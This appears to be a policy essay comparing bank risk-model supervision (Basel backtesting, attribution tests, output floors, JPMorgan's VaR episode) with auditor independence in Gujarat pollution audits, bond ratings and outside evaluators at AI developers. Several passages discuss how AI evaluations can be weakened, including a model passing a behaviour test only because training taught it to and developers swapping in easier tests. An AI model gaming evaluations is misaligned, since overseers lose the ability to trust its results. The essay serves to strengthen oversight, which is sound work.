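| True exception rate | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
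| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject one accurate model in nine and still accept nearly half of the models that produce exceptions at twice the permitted rate. The Committee therefore has a middle zone, in which the bank can offer more evidence before the supervisor decides what to do.

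A small understatement of VaR is enough to double the exception rate. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model with exceptions on 2% of days instead of 1% has a VaR about 12% too low. The capital multipliers are meant to correct for this. Five exceptions in 250 days, a rate of 2%, raise the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. This increases capital by 13%, which is about enough to restore the right level.

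However, the correction applies only if the bank leaves the green zone. Weighting each multiplier by its probability gives an average of about 1.66 for the model with a 2% rate and 1.53 for an accurate one. If the weaker model's capital figure is also 12% too low, the bank using it would need about 4% less capital on average than a bank with an accurate model (0.88 × 1.66 / 1.53 ≈ 0.96). A modest understatement therefore still benefits the bank slightly, unless it fears its supervisor's attention.

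Backtesting is much better at finding large understatements, but it takes weeks. A 99% VaR that is half the correct size would produce exceptions on about 12% of days, and the fifth exception would come after about 41 trading days on average. That is eight weeks, the same as the time between JPMorgan's change of model and the order to stop trading. Backtesting would probably have exposed a model that understated risk by half, but only after the traders had built most of the portfolio.

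The rules also discourage banks from leaving out awkward days. Any day for which a bank cannot calculate its VaR or its profit and loss counts as an exception. Under such a rule, a bank that fails to produce a figure, as Lehman Brothers did for its Archstone deal, does at least as badly as one that produces a poor figure.

### Tests for each trading desk

A bank-wide backtest can hide a bad model on one desk, because gains elsewhere may offset its losses. The current Basel standard therefore also grants permission to use internal models desk by desk. A desk loses that permission if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% confidence or more than 30 at 97.5%. It must then use the standardised approach, in which regulators set the same formulas for every bank.

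These limits are generous. On the 99% test alone, a desk with three times the permitted exception rate would pass 96% of the time, and one with five times the rate about half the time. The Committee may have set them loosely because a single desk's results vary more than a whole bank's.

Each desk must also pass the profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model covers the sources of the desk's profits and losses. For each of the last 250 trading days, the bank calculates two results for the positions the desk held the evening before. One comes from the systems the bank uses to value its trades, and the other comes from applying the risk model to that day's real market movements. If the model leaves out something important, such as the difference in price between two similar bonds, the two results will differ.

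The bank compares them in two ways:

- **Rank correlation.** It ranks the days from worst to best by each set of results and calculates how closely the rankings agree. A perfect match gives 1.
- **Distribution gap.** For every level of profit or loss, it finds the share of days on which each set of results fell at or below that level. The measure, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference between the two shares.

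A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk must use the standardised approach. It can use its model again only when it returns to the green zone and has met the backtesting limits over the past year.

Two measures are necessary because each can miss errors that the other detects. A risk model that shows every gain and loss at half its true size ranks the days perfectly, so its correlation is 1. But if results follow a normal distribution around zero, the distribution gap is about 0.16, and the desk fails. A model that showed 70% of every gain and loss would have a gap of about 0.085, just inside the green zone. Backtesting would probably catch this error, because VaR would be 30% too low and exceptions would occur on about 5% of days.

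The attribution test might well have missed JPMorgan's spreadsheet error. The faulty formula affected the estimate of how much markets tend to move, and a model can get that estimate wrong but still value a portfolio correctly when given the day's actual movement. The test is better at detecting risks that a model leaves out than risks whose size it gets wrong.

Granting permission desk by desk can also tempt a bank to use its internal model only where it gives the lower figure. JPMorgan's staff tried something similar with two capital models in March 2012. Patrick Hagan, who had built the new VaR model, proposed dividing the credit portfolio between the two models in whatever way produced the lowest total. He thought the bank might be giving up $6.3 billion by not doing so. Colleagues told him not to put such ideas in writing, but according to Levin's letter, the bank let the CIO make an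 initial division on this basis. Positions then had to stay in the group they were assigned to.

Hagan argued that the formula was so arbitrary that there was nothing wrong with finding its best result. He had a point about the formula, but if every bank did this, each bank's capital requirement would depend on how well it searched for loopholes. The Basel Committee now forbids a bank to leave a desk out of the internal model in order to use a lower standardised figure. The bank must explain its choices in writing, and a desk that it leaves out cannot use the internal model for at least a year.

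### The output floor

The last safeguard limits how much a bank can gain from all its internal models together. Under the final Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, a bank's total RWA may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give:

RWA = max (RWA using internal models, 0.725 × standardised RWA)

If a bank has standardised RWA of €100 billion and new models cut its own figure from €80 billion to €65 billion, a 72.5% floor means its official RWA falls by only €7.5 billion, to €72.5 billion, instead of by €15 billion. Any further cut in the bank's own figure would not lower its official RWA. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions that last longer.

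The floor is the only one of these rules that works even if nobody can tell whether a model understates risk. But a bank can still cut its RWA until it reaches the floor. Because the floor applies to total RWA, a bank with cautious credit models can also use optimistic trading models without reaching it. And, as Colliard argues, a floor can give riskier banks above it more reason to choose optimistic models.

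| Rule | What it makes harder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Adopting a much lower reading before an outsider has examined it | Models used only for internal limits |
| Backtesting | Scaling VaR down | Small understatements and very rare losses |
| Attribution test | Leaving risks out or valuing them crudely | Wrong estimates of how much markets move |
| Desk-level permission | Hiding a bad desk in a good average, or picking the cheaper method for each desk | Moderate understatements on a single desk |
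| Output floor | Cutting total RWA far below the standardised figure | Any cut that stays above the floor |

Regulators have begun to treat the floor as a partial substitute for approval. The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) wants far fewer changes to credit models to need permission, partly because floors now constrain the results. This would free supervisors to focus on large changes. The reasoning is less convincing for a bank well above its floor, which could still get the full benefit of a change.

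### What supervision has achieved

The largest test of approved models was the European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021. Its teams made 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The resulting corrections and restrictions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the reviewed models by about €275 billion, or 12%. The central bank let the banks keep using their models as long as they fixed the problems.

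National supervisors had approved many of these models before the European Central Bank took over the supervision of large euro-area banks in 2014, but that approval had evidently not been enough to keep the models in line with the rules. The upward correction also fits the statistical evidence that banks underestimate credit risk when their estimates determine how much capital they must hold. But the 12% increase doesn't measure that bias, because part of it comes from safety margins. Supervisors often add these when data are poor or documents are missing, even if they haven't shown that a bank's estimates are too low.

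Backtesting penalties have had smaller effects. *Last orders at the VAR*, a Risk.net article, covers the aftermath of the market turmoil in late 2018. BNP Paribas had eight exceptions, which raised its multiplier from 3 to 3.75. State Street and the US unit of Credit Suisse had four each, one short of a penalty. The VaR-based charge made up less than a tenth of the market-risk charges at the eight largest US banks, and the article concludes that the consequences should not be overstated. The consequences may be larger than this suggests, at least in the EU, where exceptions also raise the multiplier on a second charge based on a period of stress. Barclays had five exceptions in 2025, just enough to put it in the amber zone.

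NatWest's experience is closer to what the rules are supposed to produce. In 2021 its market-risk RWA rose by £1.5 billion as it moved from Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that was about to end, to its replacement, Sonia. *NatWest gets VAR model approval as transition from Libor continues*, also on Risk.net, reports that regulators approved an updated model that the bank expected to reverse the increase. The bank had a specific reason for the change, unrelated to wanting more risk, and kept reporting the higher figure until regulators approved the new model. No later evidence on the new model's accuracy is public, so although the bank followed the procedure well, the reduction is only plausibly justified.

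### Relief during the pandemic

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, markets moved so violently that many banks had several exceptions within weeks, and their multipliers were about to rise. Regulators eased the effect on capital requirements. The European Central Bank lowered a separate multiplier that it sets at its discretion. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out. In June the EU changed its law so that supervisors could ignore exceptions from 2020 and 2021 when setting a bank's multiplier, if the exceptions did not result from faults in the model.

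There was a good case for intervening, because higher volatility had already raised VaR and therefore banks' capital requirements. A higher multiplier would have raised those requirements again while banks were absorbing losses, and might have pushed them to sell into falling markets. The exceptions were also weaker evidence against the models than their number suggested. The probabilities in the backtesting table assume that days are independent, but six exceptions in the same turbulent fortnight are closer to a single observation.

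The argument against restricting model changes during a breach is that an accurate risk model matters most in a crisis. Historical simulation reacts slowly to changing markets, and a run of exceptions (days when losses exceed the model's estimate) is how this comes to light. It is also hard to tell a faulty model from bad luck, and a bank will nearly always blame bad luck.

Ignoring bad periods can also distort the record. Suppose a bank has one exception in each of four calm years and nine in a turbulent one. Its total of 13 over five years is close to the 12.5 expected from an accurate model. Without the turbulent year, it has four exceptions in four years, compared with an expected ten. The accurate model then looks too cautious, and the bank can argue for replacing it with one that gives lower risk estimates.

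The authorities could have avoided this by counting every exception and suspending the penalty. The European Central Bank's approach was close to that, and resembled openly raising a limit for a stated reason. The change in EU law was more like changing the measure, because it altered the count that determined the penalty, although banks still had to record the exceptions. Both gave much the same relief. An important difference from JPMorgan's case is that banks did not make either decision themselves, but the supervisors also had an interest in avoiding a wave of bad results.

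### The rules in late 2026

The attribution test and desk-level permission are part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a set of market-risk standards that the Basel Committee adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019. Canada and Japan have applied the standards. The EU has postponed them twice and is now due to apply them from 1 January 2027.

In June 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which would ease the rules on internal models until the end of 2029. Banks would still calculate the attribution test, but failing it would not affect their capital requirements. The Commission's reason is that several trading desks have had trouble passing even where their models may not be at fault. This is plausible for a well-hedged desk, whose gains and losses nearly cancel. The small remainder may consist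 largely of minor differences between two computer systems, which can sharply reduce the correlation the test measures. Because banks would still produce test results, supervisors could use the three years to find out which failures point to a faulty model.

The same regulation would let a bank whose requirement rises under the new rules apply a multiplier to cancel the increase. If the current method gives €100 million and the new one €125 million, the multiplier is 0.8 and the requirement stays at €100 million. The Commission argues that European banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage to competitors in countries that have delayed or softened the standards. Like OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards, the multiplier lets the least strict competitor influence the limit.

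Banks must recalculate the multiplier every three months using their current methods, so they will have to run the old and new methods alongside each other. If supervisors published the results, outsiders could see how much of any change came from the measure.

The regulation did not take effect immediately, because the European Parliament and the EU's member governments had time to object. *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026) reports that it was still awaiting entry into force on 3 August, when the EBA published advice on applying the new rules. Britain expects to apply the new standardised approach from 2027 and the rules for internal models from 2028.

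The United States is further behind. In March 2026 its regulators withdrew a contested 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposals depart from the international standards in places and give no clear starting date. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to complete the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

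The Federal Reserve's model-risk guidance of April 2026, which is already in use, covers a bank's models generally, including those behind internal limits. It calls for reviewers with real standing, which addresses the weakness the OCC found at JPMorgan. But it is guidance on good practice and doesn't require a US bank to get permission before changing a model it uses only for its own limits.

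## Who appoints and pays the assessor: experiments and AI practice

A European bank needs a supervisor's permission to make large changes to its internal model. Most AI developers have no such supervisor, but several now invite outside organisations to check their evaluations. The developer usually chooses the organisation and decides what it may see. The best evidence on how such arrangements affect an assessor's findings comes from factories in India.

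### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report differently if the plants neither chose nor paid them.

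The existing system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

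The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four features:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
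4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the re-checks. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and "dust" means particulate matter from boilers.

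| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a pollutant was within its limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of dust readings were over the limit, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors seem to have invented readings that complied without standing out. A score just inside a limit, like xAI's on its honesty test, is therefore worth re-checking.

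The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and not by attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant within its limit when they worked under the new system. A comparison that also uses the re-checks finds an effect in the same direction for these firms, but it is less conclusive.

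Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and often remained over the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an accurate report.

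The researchers introduced all parts of the new system together, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

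When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

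*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why the difference disappeared, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

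S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which reduced the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points. That saved the issuer about $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

However, the comparison does not show which ratings were right. Companies that pay an agency may also share more private information with it, so some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. The researchers in Gujarat could resolve such doubts by measuring the pollution again, but Jiang and colleagues could only compare the ratings with those of another agency, which issuers were already paying.

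The increase in ratings was also much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, perhaps because investors would stop trusting an agency that inflated every issuer's rating. Having the measured party pay the assessor seems to do more damage when nobody else examines the assessor's work.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report (Huo, 2026), describes doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see and who controls publication.

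The developers choose the assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to other organisations. It had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" a month later.

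Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include expertise and independence, which means, for example, not owning shares in the company being evaluated. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. A developer could reject a critic for lacking expertise, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

Payment is less of a problem, at least at METR. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free tokens from developers, the units in which they charge for using their models, and it discloses this. Accenture, a consulting company, would normally work for a fee. A fee from the developer would raise the same concern as the plants' payments in Gujarat.

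Assessors' access varies a great deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access.

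Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, said it had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted it but was not on an approved list.

NPR also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. One of the company's managers said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

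These restrictions make it harder to detect a change of measure made under pressure. Much of the evidence about JPMorgan's motives came from internal messages. An assessor who saw every test result but no internal messages could probably establish that a developer had replaced a test, but not that somebody had wanted a lower score. An employee who knew the reason might not risk telling the assessor if the company would hear about the conversation.

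### Who controls publication

Anthropic has given up some control over what METR publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR review agreed under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions.

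Even a veto that a company seldom uses can distort the published record. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%, though each published review may be honest. A veto may also make evaluators more cautious about what they write, and counting the blocked reviews would not measure that effect.

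According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the team of evaluators that arrived in October. Anthropic can remove confidential information, but METR may disclose that it has done so and whether any finding depended on the removed information.

The company soon removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of its AI research, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger METR was assessing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

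The earlier review had no redactions, but it drew only on an internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. The November assessment drew on much more private data. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but also more information that the company will want to keep secret. Outsiders may therefore have to take more of the best-informed evaluators' findings on trust.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fewer redactions that mattered. According to the report, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. But the pilot was voluntary, so it provides no evidence about developers that do not take part.

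The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Mainly METR's donors |
| Who re-checks the work | Rarely anyone | Engineering colleges | Readers, where the evidence is public |

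METR is therefore paid as assessors were under the new system but chosen as they were under the old one. It doesn't need a fee from Anthropic, but it needs access, which Anthropic can refuse to renew. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it is well funded.

There is no sign that METR has softened its conclusions for this reason. Its reviews have disputed Anthropic's arguments, and it published both the original and updated versions of one review, with a description of the changes.

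### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to the framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve the change or agree with the justification.

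The 30-day period can end after a model's release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A developer that did the same under SB 53 could wait until 22 days after the release to publish its justification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires quicker reporting. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of an updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. They must also keep a log of how and why the framework changed. Officials can ask about a suspicious revision while the people who made it still remember their reasons.

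Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifically forbids a developer from changing a capability threshold after a model has reached it. Both regulate how the developer discloses and explains the change. Similar rules would have exposed JPMorgan's new risk model to outsiders much earlier, but would not have kept the old one in use while outsiders examined the new one.

SB 53 and the EU's rules also leave developers a lot of freedom over evaluations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that both call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The European code asks for "state of the art" methods, but experts do not agree on what those are. A developer might therefore replace an evaluation with an easier one without changing its framework, and a rule about framework changes would then not apply.

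The European code requires outside evaluation for many models, but the developer appoints the evaluator and can go ahead without one if it searched early and found nobody qualified. This exception is understandable in a new field, but it gives developers less reason to help increase the supply of qualified evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it doesn't apply when a developer changes a threshold for its own convenience, because such a change is not an incident.

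Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could come many months after a threshold has changed. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its framework will find no violation if the developer rewrote the framework first. To detect a breach of the old version, the auditor has to apply that version to the same model.

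California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. By the end of July, only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all the public evaluation bodies in the sample lacked the power to act on their findings.

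### Evaluators inside laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

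The waiting period would give evaluators time to object before a developer acted on a favourable result, and the power to block training would give their findings consequences. Their independence would depend on who appoints them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. But those inspectors work for the public regulator, while METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

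David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that established companies will support rules they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. A company that already hosts evaluators would find the duty easier to meet than a newcomer would. Exempting smaller developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold, would remove much of this advantage, but large developers might still shape the rules to suit themselves.

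### Objections to outside assessors

Developers know their own models best and have much of the necessary expertise, so an outsider may miss a danger that an employee would recognise at once. Von Arx makes a related argument that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. But expertise is mostly a reason to let insiders design and explain tests, not to give them the final say on the results. A specialist developed JPMorgan's new model, and its worst known error was in a division that any careful reviewer could have checked.

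There are also few outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that campaigns for better independent evaluation, has twelve member organisations, and not all of them can test for every danger. By comparison, 42 audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat. Drawing at random from two or three qualified organisations would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest one, but the developer could guess which would be drawn, and the evaluators would know that they would soon be assessing the same developer again.

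The shortage is less serious for re-checks, because a small team can keep many assessors honest. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

that at least one of them will be measured again. In AI, a second organisation could repeat a random selection of a developer's evaluations without repeating all of them. It would need access to the same model and the same test conditions.

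Critics also doubt that the outside evaluators are independent. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members belong to one network, which grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much of its funding to catastrophic risks from AI. Some people have moved between evaluators, their funders and the developers. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at a charitable funder. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have also attacked evaluators over links to effective altruism.

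These ties could bias evaluators in either direction. Former employees and people who hope to work for a developer may be too lenient. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Random assignment would help reduce leniency, because a developer could no longer reward it with more work. It would not correct a belief that all the evaluators share, so the pool would also need more varied funders and views.

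Publishing the evidence is a partial remedy for both. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly. In her view, readers should have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should rely on its judgement as little as possible. Her argument is persuasive but weakest where developers redact the most, and she accepts that redactions will prevent full transparency.

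The last objection is that fixed tests become outdated. Auditors in Gujarat measured a standard list of pollutants against legal limits, using long-established laboratory methods. Cotra considers the science of losing control of AI too young for a similar standard test. Developers' claims are often too vague to verify, and a model may do well on a test of its behaviour only because its training taught it to pass. She would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence than certify a developer's existing claims.

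This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but not against independent assessors. Somebody has to decide when a test has stopped being useful, and an evaluator who gains nothing from a low score can judge that better than the developer. The evaluator could replace the test and run both the old and new tests on the same model. This would keep an old test from becoming permanent without letting the developer choose the replacement alone.

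### From factories to AI developers

The finding that should apply best to AI is that the same audit firms reported differently when the arrangements changed. An evaluator's reputation therefore offers only limited protection against pressure from the organisation it assesses. Gujarat's old system also had certificates, rotation and penalties on paper, so similar rules for AI evaluators would probably not be enough if developers still hired them and nobody checked their work.

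The 80% fall in false reports is not a good estimate for AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat apparently made up their readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything similar. The more likely problems are that a developer chooses a favourable test, limits what the evaluator sees or stops using the evaluator after a bad review. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

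The accuracy bonus would be particularly hard to copy in AI evaluation. A pollution reading can be checked against another taken a few days later. Two organisations can repeat the same AI evaluation, but if the test misses a danger, both will get the same wrong result. Paying evaluators for agreement might then discourage them from trying a better test. A bonus makes much more sense for checking whether a developer reported its scores correctly than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

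AI evaluators also rely more on cooperation from the organisation they assess. A plant might clean up before a scheduled visit, but an auditor could still take a sample and send it to a laboratory. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should help, because evaluators can look for some of the answers themselves.

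The plants in Gujarat had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An AI evaluator has to rely mostly on publicity, investors and the developer's own promises to give its report any effect. These may be enough to get a response. Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met five days after METR published its doubts, but the company still decided what meeting the threshold would require it to do.
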